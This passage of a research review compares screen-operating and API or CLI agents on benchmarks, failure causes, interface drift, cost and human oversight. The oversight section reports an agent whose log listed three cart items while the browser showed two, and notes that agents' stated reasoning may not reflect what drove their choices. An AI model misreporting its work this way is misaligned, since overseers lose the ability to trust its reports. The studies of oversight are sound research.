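The ban makes sense because without it, nobody could tell whether a success came from the skill layer or from the agent bypassing it. But it also prevents Codex and Claude Code from working as they normally do. For example, one task required three Zoom settings and named the plain text file that stores them. An agent allowed to edit that file could have written the values directly.

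*A Decade in a Day* suggests that letting an agent write code can make a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 17.4% of 368 tasks through CLI-Anything and 68.5% of the same tasks by writing code against each application's own SDK. Its success rate rose from 2.1% to 58.3% in the presentation program Impress and from 45.2% to 96.8% in the design program FreeCAD. A test of a skill layer can therefore badly underestimate what an agent can do when it is allowed to write code.

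That experiment had no GUI agents, so it doesn't show that agents work better through code than through the screen. Even on *OpenComputer*'s terminal-friendly tasks, GUI agents did better than a CLI agent that was free to write scripts. The 440-task study supports a narrower conclusion, that today's ready-made skill layers often work worse than the screen, but it did not test unconstrained coding agents.

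### How each kind fails

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs from each side's best agent and assigned each run one main cause. On the CLI side, 93.8% of the failures were mainly caused by gaps in coverage or skills that did not work as documented. In one such run, the agent had to change the visible labels of four objects in a FreeCAD document. The skill tried to read FreeCAD's own file format as if it were the skill's private project format, and crashed. The agent found no other command for changing labels and declared the task infeasible.

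Wrong defaults caused other CLI failures. One agent, asked to add a sphere labeled "Planet" in FreeCAD, also gave the object the internal name "Planet". The GUI would have named the object "Sphere" by default and changed only the label. The verifier looked for an object named "Sphere", so it rejected the work.

An agent may also guess when it can't see how an application works. In one task it had to change Audacity's default sample format to 32-bit float, but the skills did not cover Audacity's preferences. The agent found a setting with a plausible name and used that. Audacity stores this preference under a different name, as the number 524293, so the real setting never changed. The researchers counted cases like this as coverage gaps when the skills lacked the needed information.

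The main fault was the workflow in 61.3% of the GUI runs and finding or operating a control in the other 38.7%. The half-drawn draw.io diagram shows that an agent can know what the result should look like and still fail to complete a long workflow. The Zoom task shows a problem with controls. The agent had to turn on a blurred background with hardware acceleration, but at the end the settings file still showed the background feature as off. In the case of the missing Audacity export, the agent failed to check the result. The study gives no separate percentage for such failures because it counts each one under the workflow or control problem that came with it.

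Since so many failures involved the workflow, the researchers rewrote 176 tasks to include the menu paths, the order of the steps and the dialogs to confirm, then gave them to GPT-5.4 again. For example, the instructions for creating the three Audacity tracks now said to open the Tracks menu and choose Add New, then Mono Track. The runs became shorter, but the pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task. The average share of checkpoints passed rose from 74.0% to 75.8%. GUI agents thus seem to know, or can work out, most of what the directions contained. They have more trouble carrying out a long sequence without losing track.

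### When the screen changes

A GUI agent that looks at each new screenshot should be less likely than an older click script to break when an interface changes, because it can search for a button that has moved. Zhang and colleagues, however, expected GUI agents to be "highly susceptible" to redesigns, pop-ups and renamed controls, much like those scripts. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have deliberately changed an interface and measured the drop in performance.

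The simplest tests change one picture and ask the model to find a control in it. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) did this with 390 steps from recorded web tasks and three related 7-billion-parameter models. Zooming the browser out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Restyling the page and shuffling its buttons mostly had little overall effect, ranging from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 2.8. When the instruction named the target directly, restyling still changed whether the answer was correct in roughly one case in ten, but the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

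Redesigning a whole site changes more than its appearance. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six front ends in the styles of different eras of the web. Search boxes moved, tables of contents appeared or disappeared, and one modern version of the shop had pop-up advertisements. The tasks and content stayed the same, and people completed about 97% of the tasks in every version.

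The agents were small open models that scored low throughout. When Qwen-3 VL 8B received screenshots with numbered controls, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the version. When it read the page's code or accessibility tree instead, its success rates on the best and worst versions differed by only 7 or 8 points, apparently because a page's underlying text changes less than its appearance.

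Training on one version could make a model worse at using others. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, a text-reading model, on only the oldest version. It then scored 23.0% on that version and progressively less on newer ones, down to 9.7% on the fifth. Without this training, the model scored 18.8% on the fifth version.

*REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) found the same problem with recorded experience when it tested phone agents on nine Android apps before and after real updates. These agents can save effort by replaying a path of actions that worked earlier. Paths from the current version raised a small model's success rate by 45.6 points, but paths from the previous version lowered it from 47.7% with no recordings to 37.6%.

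In 62.2% of runs, a step that the update had broken still tapped something without warning, and the agent typically noticed the problem only three steps later. For example, if an app moves "Share" into a menu and puts a different button with a similar label in its place, the recorded tap still works but opens the wrong screen.

A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 97.5% of the tasks on the new versions by looking at each screen afresh. *REBASE* gives no score for it on the old versions, but the redesigns could have lowered its score by at most 2.5 points. The tasks were short and used nine open-source apps, so the result may not apply to complicated business systems. Still, it suggests that ordinary redesigns are much less of a problem for a strong model that can see the current screen than for agents that rely on memorized paths or narrow training.

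Interruptions are a harder test, and they affect strong models too. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without everyday disturbances. Six frameworks used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts of up to 10 steps. Every framework did worse with the disturbances, losing 13.8% to 78.6% of the success rate it had without them.

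Changes to appearance caused the smallest average relative loss, 16.0%. The loss was 23.1% for controls that behaved unexpectedly, 26.7% for misleading or contradictory content, and 35.3% for delays and interruptions. On phones, an incoming call or a notification could make every task fail. The 10-step limit probably made the losses larger, since closing a pop-up or going back uses up steps.

The software around the model greatly affected how well agents handled disturbances. Two phone frameworks using GPT-5.5, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each completed 40.0% of the undisturbed tasks. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed 25.7% and AppAgent 8.6%. Interruptions also lowered success in earlier phone tests. In *D-GARA* (2025), the average drop was more than 17.5%, and one small model trained specifically to operate GUIs fell from 59.87% to 26.97%.

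There is still little direct evidence on how changing a single control affects an agent's performance. *WebPageBench* could provide it, because it can swap a pop-up calendar for a typed date field while leaving the task and its verifier unchanged. But its published leaderboard combines the scores for all the variants, so it doesn't show how much the swap matters.

### When the API changes

The maker of an API can publish a new version while keeping the old one available, which gives developers time to adapt. Redesigned screens usually reach everyone at once. But APIs change often too. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) examined 11 official changes made from 2022 to 2026 to the APIs of the payment company Stripe and the note-taking service Notion. For instance, Stripe renamed a parameter that controls settlement timing and replaced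 its methods for retrieving an upcoming invoice with one for previewing invoices.

When a tool's parameter is renamed, a language model that receives the new tool description can use the new name, whereas an ordinary program that still sends the old one will fail. To measure how well models do this, Chattopadhyay and colleagues altered the tools in 300 function-calling problems and tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Renaming and reordering parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and adding outdated examples to the descriptions lowered it by 1.3. Adding one similar-looking tool lowered it by 4.7 points, even though the correct tool had not changed. On a different set of problems with heavier changes, the closed model GPT-4o-mini fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

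A harness could also detect most of the new errors. Of the 22 problems that Qwen solved before all the changes and failed afterwards, 20 produced calls that were visibly invalid or incomplete. When the researchers returned the validation errors to the model and let it try again, it solved 19 of the 22. Checking a call against a schema reveals many mismatches before anything happens. On the outdated phone paths, by contrast, most broken steps still had something to tap, and a tap on the wrong button is a valid action.

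Schemas can't catch a change in what a call does, however, if the call's format stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a call that asks GitHub's official MCP server to create a code repository and supplies only the repository's name. Given the same call, version 1.3 of the server creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. If a company returns to the older version after a faulty update, an agent that had been creating private repositories will start creating public ones without receiving an error.

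A tool's behavior can change even when its description stays the same. In version 0.22.2 of the database server DBHub, a certain call could alter a database in what was supposed to be read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejects that call, but both versions describe the tool identically, so an agent could not learn of the change by rereading the description. An agent can protect itself against a changed default by stating the value it wants. When the call specified a private repository, both GitHub versions treated it as private.

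Newer releases of an application can be easier for agents to operate. *A Decade in a Day* also compares four releases of each of six desktop applications, with two models writing code against each release's own SDK. Both models succeeded more often with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. Between QGIS 3.10 and 3.44, the success rate rose from 41% to 69% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 33% to 65% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

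One QGIS task shows where such gains can come from. The agent had to color a map of countries by economic output, using intervals of equal width. In the old release, it had to work out eleven intervals and assemble them through a long series of poorly documented calls, and it gave up after 33 turns. In the new release, a single operation creates all the intervals from the width, and the agent finished in 11 turns. QGIS's developers had made the change for people who write scripts, but it also helped the agent.

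The researchers included only tasks that were possible in every release, so these gains do not cover functions that an update removed. If a software maker removes a function without replacing it, rereading the documentation will not help an API agent. The agent needs another way to get the same result, which may be through the application's own screen.

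## What does each cost in time, tokens and money?

The time, tokens and money a task takes depend on how often the model runs, how many tokens it reads and writes each time, how long the agent waits for the software, and how many attempts fail. GUI agents usually run the model more often because they take more steps, and use more tokens each time because they read more screenshots. API agents add to these totals in other ways, mostly by reading long lists of tools and attempting tasks they can't finish.

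### Tokens

AI companies charge by the token, with one price for tokens the model reads and a higher one for tokens it writes. If the model reads *xₜ* tokens and writes *yₜ* tokens at step *t*, a run of *n* steps costs:

cost = Σ (*p*ᵢₙ *xₜ* + *p*ₒᵤₜ *yₜ*), summed over *t* = 1, …, *n*

A model keeps no memory between calls, so it has to process the instructions, tool descriptions and history again at every step. If the instructions and tool descriptions take *b* tokens and each step adds *s* tokens to the history, mostly for a new screenshot, the model processes *nb* + *sn*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens over *n* steps. With illustrative values of *b* = 3,000 and *s* = 1,500, that is 112,500 tokens for 10 steps and 375,000 for 20, so doubling the steps more than triples the input. Providers usually charge less for text the model has processed recently, which reduces the cost of this repetition.

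A harness can also save tokens by deleting old screenshots. In tests of an agent with both screen actions and MCP tools, *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) found that the number of screenshots in the history affected token use more than anything else the researchers adjusted. Leaving out the screenshot after a successful tool call barely reduced accuracy, since the tool had already returned the result as text.

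But deleting too many screenshots can increase token use. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) limited Claude Sonnet 4.6 to three screenshots in context on 51 tasks. The agent had to find its place again more often, and its steps per task rose from 67.1 to 78.0. Total tokens rose from 1.64 million to 1.76 million, and the agent completed one fewer task.

### Long tool lists

An API agent reads few or no images, but it must read the description of every tool it might use. If a tool server offers 50 tools and each description takes 200 tokens (again invented figures), the model reads 10,000 tokens of descriptions at each step, even if it only calls `create_event`.

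*The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that giving web agents tools generally increased their average token use, most of all for an agent with a very large library of API tools. That agent also spent extra steps searching for and inspecting tools, so the library did not reliably shorten its work.

Shell access avoids much of this token use because one tool can run any command. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared a shell with fixed lists of tools on office work, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The shell agents scored higher in every comparison and used fewer tokens than agents that called the listed tools one at a time. Also giving the shell agents the listed tools generally increased token use and did not detectably improve the overall score.

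*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also found that simple coding agents that called business platforms' APIs from a terminal matched or beat both GUI agents and MCP agents at a competitive cost. Each task needed only a few API calls on one platform, and the platforms had good APIs. The results therefore support using code rather than tool lists where an API exists, but they don't apply to software without one.

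### Waiting

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that model calls for planning and reflection caused most of the delay when GUI agents worked on OSWorld tasks, and that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. The agents sometimes needed tens of minutes for tasks that take a person a few minutes.

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent timings. This benchmark runs every agent on the same virtual machine setup, where the agents receive screenshots and send mouse and keyboard input. It times each agent from when it gets its instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit. To keep testing affordable, the benchmark uses 50 OSWorld tasks and 52 *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that preserve the ranking of agents on larger sets. Scores are averages that include partial credit.

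GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting took 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task, of which 12.7 seconds went to carrying out actions and returning screenshots. A faster connection cut the 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but the total rose to 99.0 seconds per task. Screenshots now arrived before the application had finished responding, so the agent took extra steps. For example, after it opened a Save As dialog, it received a screenshot without the dialog and 5.8 seconds later asked for a new one.

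Reducing an agent's reasoning can also make it slower. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview moved from low to medium reasoning, it wrote more than twice as many tokens, but its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. On the low setting, the agent kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. But the same change didn't improve the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on OSWorld, and it doubled the time taken.

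Batching several actions into one response is a more dependable way to save time. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

### Failed attempts

The average time, tokens or money used per completed task, counting failed attempts, is the average per attempt divided by the success rate. In the 440-task comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the best GUI agent averaged 455.8 seconds per attempt and succeeded 59.1% of the time, while the best CLI agent averaged 188.1 seconds and succeeded 48.2% of the time. That works out to about 771 and 390 seconds per completed task, so the CLI agent was about twice as fast even though it failed more often.

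However, the CLI agent had the newer model, and the comparison comes out the other way for the three models that the researchers tested through both interfaces:

| Model | GUI, per attempt | GUI, per completed task | CLI, per attempt | CLI, per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 456 s | 771 s | 254 s | 1,047 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 346 s | 620 s | 249 s | 1,024 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 245 s | 500 s | 209 s | 828 s |
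| GPT-5.5 | not tested | not tested | 188 s | 390 s |
| GPT-5.5, repaired skills | not tested | not tested | 163 s | 235 s |

With the same model, CLI attempts were shorter on average, but they failed so often that the time per success was 36% to 66% higher. These agents had only the incomplete skills, and some attempts may have been short because the agent found no suitable skill and gave up. GPT-5.5's attempts became even shorter after the researchers repaired the skills.

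The figures per completed task are averages over the whole set, so an agent that keeps trying for 1,047 seconds won't necessarily succeed. If a task needs a command that is missing, more attempts won't help.

Failed GUI runs tend to cost more than successful ones. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, found that failed runs by two small models took 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones, often because the agent was repeating itself. In their system, a small model does the routine steps, and a monitor switches to a larger model when the small one seems stuck. The larger model also checks the work at milestones. Compared with using the large model throughout, this cut costs by up to 74.6% and time by up to 45.8%, with a similar success rate.

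Knowing the procedure beforehand also saves an agent time. When Zhou and colleagues added directions to 176 GUI tasks, the average run fell from 397 to 315 seconds.

### The price of the same job by screen and by API

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported an early measurement of cost in dollars for *AXIS*, a hybrid agent that operates Microsoft Word through API calls where it can and through the screen where it can't. Its API calls go through a skill layer built on Word's native API.

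AXIS builds that layer itself. An agent practices on sample documents, either following help pages or trying out its own ideas. Other agents turn useful parts of the recordings of this practice into code, replace each screen operation with an API call if the documentation lists one, and test the result. AXIS produced 73 skills from 6 basic actions and 347 documents.

On 50 tasks in Microsoft Word, AXIS averaged 29.9 seconds and $0.20 per task, while UFO, a GUI-based agent, averaged 59.5 seconds and $0.40. AXIS completed 84% of the tasks and UFO completed 52%, so each completed task cost about $0.24 with AXIS and $0.77 with UFO. These costs cover only the model calls made during the tasks, not the building of AXIS's skills.

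Lu and colleagues also had people do five Word tasks by hand and with each agent:

| | By hand | UFO | AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks: time | 61.8 s | 104.6 s | 18.2 s |
| Easier tasks: success | 100% | 75.0% | 98.3% |
| Easier tasks: model cost | none | $0.60 | $0.07 |
| Harder tasks: time | 167.6 s | 155.5 s | 57.1 s |
| Harder tasks: success | 97.5% | 45.0% | 95.0% |
| Harder tasks: model cost | none | $0.90 | $0.30 |

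AXIS saved people 65% to 70% of their time. On the easier tasks, UFO was slower than working by hand. The AXIS paper reports that mental workload fell by 38% to 53%, based on a standard NASA questionnaire. On the harder tasks, people rated the mental demand at 70.0 out of 100 by hand and 7.5 with an agent. The 7.5 rating covers agents in general, not only AXIS.

Both agents used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and Word is an unusually favorable case for an API agent because Microsoft documents its API thoroughly. Newer models should still benefit from taking fewer steps, but the savings may not be the same size.

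Reflex's *computer use is 45x more expensive than structured apis* reports a much larger ratio. In this 2026 test, Reflex, which makes tools for building web apps, gave Claude Sonnet one job in an administration panel, once through the screen and once through an API. The screen run used 551,976 input tokens, or about $2.05, and the API run used 12,151, or about $0.05, according to PromptCost's *Computer Use vs. Structured APIs*, which repeats Reflex's counts.

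This comparison is cleaner than most because it uses the same model, task and application for both agents. But it covers only one task, Reflex had to make changes before the GUI agent could complete it, and the company has a commercial interest in APIs looking cheap. The ratio would also vary widely between tasks. To look up one customer among many, a GUI agent may need dozens of screenshots and an API agent one query, but changing a setting on an open page may take the GUI agent one click.

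### Long workflows

The tasks covered so far take a person a few minutes at most. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old reimbursement site. It has to follow a PDF guide, get the amounts from receipts, match them to emails and bank records, and look up employee details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain, and the agent also has to ask the user about an inconsistency. The benchmark hosts its own copies of 31 web services so that every agent meets the same conditions. It checks an average of 27 facts at the end of each task.

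These were the results in June 2026, with up to 500 steps per task. The last column divides the cost per task by the completion rate:

| Model | Actions | Completed | Turns per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 20.6% | 103 | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | single | 18.5% | 191 | $76.10 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 18.2% | 161 | $33.60 | $185 |
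| Claude Opus 4.7 | single | 13.9% | 318 | $35.80 | $258 |
| GPT-5.5 | batched | 13.0% | 95 | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | single | 8.3% | 253 | $22.30 | $269 |
| Kimi 2.6 | single | 4.6% | 179 | $6.60 | $143 |
| MiniMax M3 | single | 4.6% | 327 | $2.40 | $52 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | single | 2.8% | 174 | $3.80 | $136 |

These costs cover more than GUI work, because the agents also used terminals and code. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 for a job with a median length of 1.6 hours, about the same as a person paid $45 an hour, and it left four out of five jobs unfinished. MiniMax M3 had a low cost per completed task, but it completed only five of 108 tasks, and somebody would have to find and redo the rest.

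Batching cut the number of turns by about half for both Opus models but lowered their costs by only 5% to 6%. The agents seem to have used most of the saving for extra work. With batching, tool calls per task rose from 191 to 482 for Opus 4.8 and from 318 to 597 for Opus 4.7. Completion rose by 2.1 points for Opus 4.8, only about two tasks, and by 4.3 points for Opus 4.7.

More steps didn't always help. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks with 150 steps as with 500. Among the best agents, each additional percentage point of completion took another 25,000 to 30,000 output tokens per task.

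### Newer prices

Costs fell sharply within three months. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on their selection of tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*. On its medium reasoning setting, it averaged 59.9%, including partial credit, at $2.91 per task. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial-credit score of 54.8% at about $72 per task. The two tests used different selections of tasks and different harnesses, but these are unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference in price. GPT-6 Astra scored 75.0% on its high setting, at $7.39 and about 15 minutes per task.

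Short tasks now cost very little. On the OSWorld selection, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting scored 91.6% for $0.11 per task. GPT-6 Astra reached the same score in about the same time for $0.71 per task. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% for about $0.01 per task.

The cheapest adequate choice depends on the task and the harness. Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on short tasks at its low setting but scored only 35.3% on long ones. On the long tasks, going from medium to high raised its score by 0.2 points and its cost by 72%. Running GPT-5.6 Luna inside the Codex harness instead of calling it directly raised its score at the low setting, lowered it at the medium setting, and took longer at both.

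### When is it worth building an integration?

Suppose that a company uses a GUI agent for some job and could pay a developer to build a programmatic interface for it. Let *F* be the cost of building and maintaining the interface, *g* the cost per task through the GUI, and *a* the cost per task through the API. Doing *N* tasks costs *gN* by GUI and *F* + *aN* by API. The two are equal at:

*N* = *F* / (*g* − *a*)

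With invented figures of *F* = $5,000, *g* = $1.00 and *a* = $0.10, the interface pays for itself after about 5,556 tasks. If the $5,000 is a yearly cost, the company must run that many tasks every year to break even. If *a* is as high as *g*, perhaps because of a very long tool list, the interface never pays for itself through cheaper runs.

Failed attempts raise the cost of each completed task. If the GUI agent completes 60% of its attempts and the API agent 90%, a completed task costs $1.67 with the GUI agent and $0.11 with the API agent, and the break-even point drops to about 3,215 completed tasks. This assumes that a failure costs no more than the attempt itself. In a payroll system, correcting one wrong payment could easily cost more than running the model for a thousand tasks.

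Falling model prices raise the break-even point. At $0.11 per task by GUI and $0.01 by API, it takes 50,000 tasks to recover the same $5,000, even though the GUI agent still costs 11 times as much per task. A company with few tasks may then do better to keep the GUI agent. But if the software's maker already publishes a suitable API, *F* covers only connecting the agent to it, and the API can pay off almost immediately.

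An agent can also build the replacement itself, which makes *F* much smaller. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model recordings of an agent doing the same kind of job three times and had it write a program to repeat the procedure. For each new task, one short model call extracts the inputs, such as an event's title and date, and the program does the rest. The program is closer to an old-fashioned automation script than to a native API, and a change in the application's screens can still break it.

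The successful programs recovered their cost after 2 to 16 uses, or 5 to 19 including the cost of the three original runs. Each use saved an estimated 94% to 99.9% of the agent's token cost. On 180 tasks in Android apps, the programs succeeded 178 times and the agents 157 times. These break-even points are so much lower than 5,556 because tokens are the only expense in writing a program, and each program does only one kind of job.

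However, only 11 of the 20 recorded attempts to write a program worked. If a successful attempt costs *C*, a failed one costs *C*_fail, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected cost of getting one working program is:

*B* = *C* + (1/*p* − 1) *C*_fail

DeepSeek Flash, one of the three models tested, used a median of 259,000 tokens in a successful attempt and 1.7 million in a failed one. If half of all attempts fail, a working program takes about 2 million tokens on average, nearly eight times as many as a successful attempt alone. The failures were on different kinds of tasks from the successes, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers could reset each application and check the result automatically, which a company may not be able to do in a live system.

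A program also has to keep working long enough to break even. If there is a probability *h* at each use that an interface change has broken the program, it lasts 1/*h* uses on average. At *h* = 0.1 that is 10 uses, too few for a program that needs 16 to break even.

Ming and colleagues therefore designed a rule for when to write a program. It estimates future uses from how often a task has come up, compares the expected savings with *B*, and caps total spending at 25% above the cost of always using the agent. In simulations based on recorded patterns of task arrivals, the rule cut token costs by 17.3% on average. That is far below the saving from a single use of a program, because many tasks don't recur often enough to justify writing one and some attempts fail.

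## Can a user see what the agent is doing and step in?

An agent's mistakes usually do less harm if the user notices them early. GUI agents should make this easier, because they work in an interface that the user already knows. Zhang and colleagues argue that each click and text entry is visible as it happens, so a user can follow the work, interrupt the agent or redirect it. API agents usually work out of sight, and the user sees only the outcome. Zhang and colleagues also expect people to trust an agent more if it follows the steps a person would take.

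In the calendar example, a user watching the GUI agent could see it click March 9 instead of March 8 and stop the agent before it saved the event. The API agent's user would read that the meeting was in the calendar, and might discover the wrong date days later. But this difference depends partly on what the harness displays, because it could show the user the whole function call, including the date, before running it.

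### What a click shows and what a call shows

A user may want to know what the agent did, what this changed, why the agent chose it, and whether there is a way to undo it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has similar questions in its list of what an agent's interface should answer. The table compares a click that the user watches with a readable record of a function call, including its inputs and result:

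| Question | Visible click | Readable tool-call record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Yes, if the user is watching and recognizes the control | Yes, with exact values |
| What did it change? | Only what appears on the screen | Only what the function returns |
| Why did the agent choose it? | No | No |
| Can the user undo it? | Sometimes, through an Undo button or a warning | Only if the description or result mentions it |

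A record of function calls can show an action more clearly than the screen does, if the functions have plain names and few inputs. For example, `minutes: 60` is easier to check than two small time fields in a form. But if the agent has a shell and writes a 40-line script, most office workers couldn't read the record, though they could follow the same job on the screen.

Both a click on the screen and an API's reply can leave out part of what changed. Saving a calendar event may also send invitations to the guests, and a user wouldn't learn this from seeing the click or from a reply that contains only the event's ID. The screen is still a useful check on what an agent writes about its own work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asked a web agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's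 log listed three items in the cart, and the person believed it, but the browser showed only two.

Users can't tell from a click or an API call alone why the agent made it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people oversee recordings of OpenAI's Operator, with the agent's plan shown as text beside its screen. Thirteen said they had to guess why it made its choices. One assumed that Operator had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

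An agent can explain both its GUI actions and its API calls, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the explanation may not reflect what drove the choice. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the displayed reasoning, or gave up on it because there was too much. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants found an agent's reasoning more helpful after a run than during it.

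Many applications have an Undo command, a trash folder or a warning before a permanent deletion. A function that an agent calls has such protections only if a developer built them in.

### Why users lose track of the screen

The standard argument works best when one person watches one agent take one step at a time. A person who spent five seconds on each of the 482 tool calls in Claude Opus 4.8's average batched run on *OSWorld 2.0* would need 40 minutes. Batching also leaves the user less time to react, since the agent may click several more times before the user finds the stop button. Eight of Tang and colleagues' participants switched back and forth between the plan and the screen and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast, even though they were watching recordings they could pause.

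A user who watches only the screen may miss some of the agent's work. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, the agent's two most common actions in computer tasks are clicks and shell commands, and this user would not see the shell commands.

The screen may also not be the user's own. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried nine agent systems for *When Should Users Check?* and found that they typically run in a remote desktop. Some let the user play back screenshots but provide no list of actions. Watching a playback is less convenient than having the application open.

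Many people don't want to watch the agent work. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, eight of 12 participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran, largely because it was slow. Someone running three agents can watch only one closely at a time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing a good job.

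Mitchell and colleagues connect this behavior to the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when something goes wrong.

### How often do people catch mistakes?

People step in when they can pause the agent and the tasks are short. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. On the assigned tasks, the average run lasted 117 seconds, and the person was in control for 24 of them.

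The participants intervened to correct errors, to get the agent past difficult controls such as dropdown menus, and to state preferences they had left out. Someone who asked for toothpaste, for instance, might not think of a brand until they see the agent choose one. This is good evidence for the standard argument, since a message at the end would have come too late. But people differed a lot in how they intervened. One group intervened often, another stepped in briefly and handed control back, a third took over late and finished the job themselves, and a fourth rarely intervened.

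People can miss an agent's errors even when they can watch it work and take over. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants used Magentic-UI, a research system with a live view of the browser, a text log and a way to take over. They ran three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

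Watching an agent can also narrow what people see. Tang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box. Each participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on eight others. With Operator, people avoided the manipulation more often for 10 of the 16 kinds, equally often for four, and less often for two. For harmful default settings, avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80.0%.

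Yet people reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns when overseeing the agent. They did better partly because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They also tended to look only at what the agent selected. One participant said of the other products on the page, "I did not even see other ones."

Users of programmatic agents had similar trouble, even though they could read all of the agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people write Python functions with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the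 requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that oversight could get worse as agents become more reliable, because users would see fewer failures that prompt them to check.

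Experienced users seem to recognize the problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 of them about ways an agent can depart from what its user expects. The failures they rated most severe were also those they rated hardest to notice. The survey collected opinions, though, and didn't test what people would notice.

The evidence on supervision is limited. None of these studies compared people watching a GUI agent with people reading an API agent's record of the same task, so they don't show which kind of agent is easier to supervise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested groups of 12 employees from one large technology company. Tang and colleagues used recordings, so their participants could object to an action but not take over. The tasks were much shorter than the hour-long workflows that people now give to agents.

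### Plans, live views and summaries

Users can have some control before the agent acts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance and planned with their agents, and they also watched them work and reviewed the results. Magentic-UI lets a user edit the agent's plan before it starts. For example, someone buying museum tickets could tell it to use the museum's official website instead of a reseller's.

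Plan-based oversight seems to be better at preventing problematic actions than at helping people stop them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people use four kinds of oversight on live websites. With the plan-based kinds, agents took problematic actions less often, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping those actions once they were visible. No kind of oversight came out best in participants' ratings, and their trust in the agent depended on the context.

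During a run, Magentic-UI describes each action in plain language and links it to a screenshot. This helps people who have been away, but many found the text long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tested three shorter formats on finished runs. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between formats. People often accepted a wrong answer because the overall process looked reasonable.

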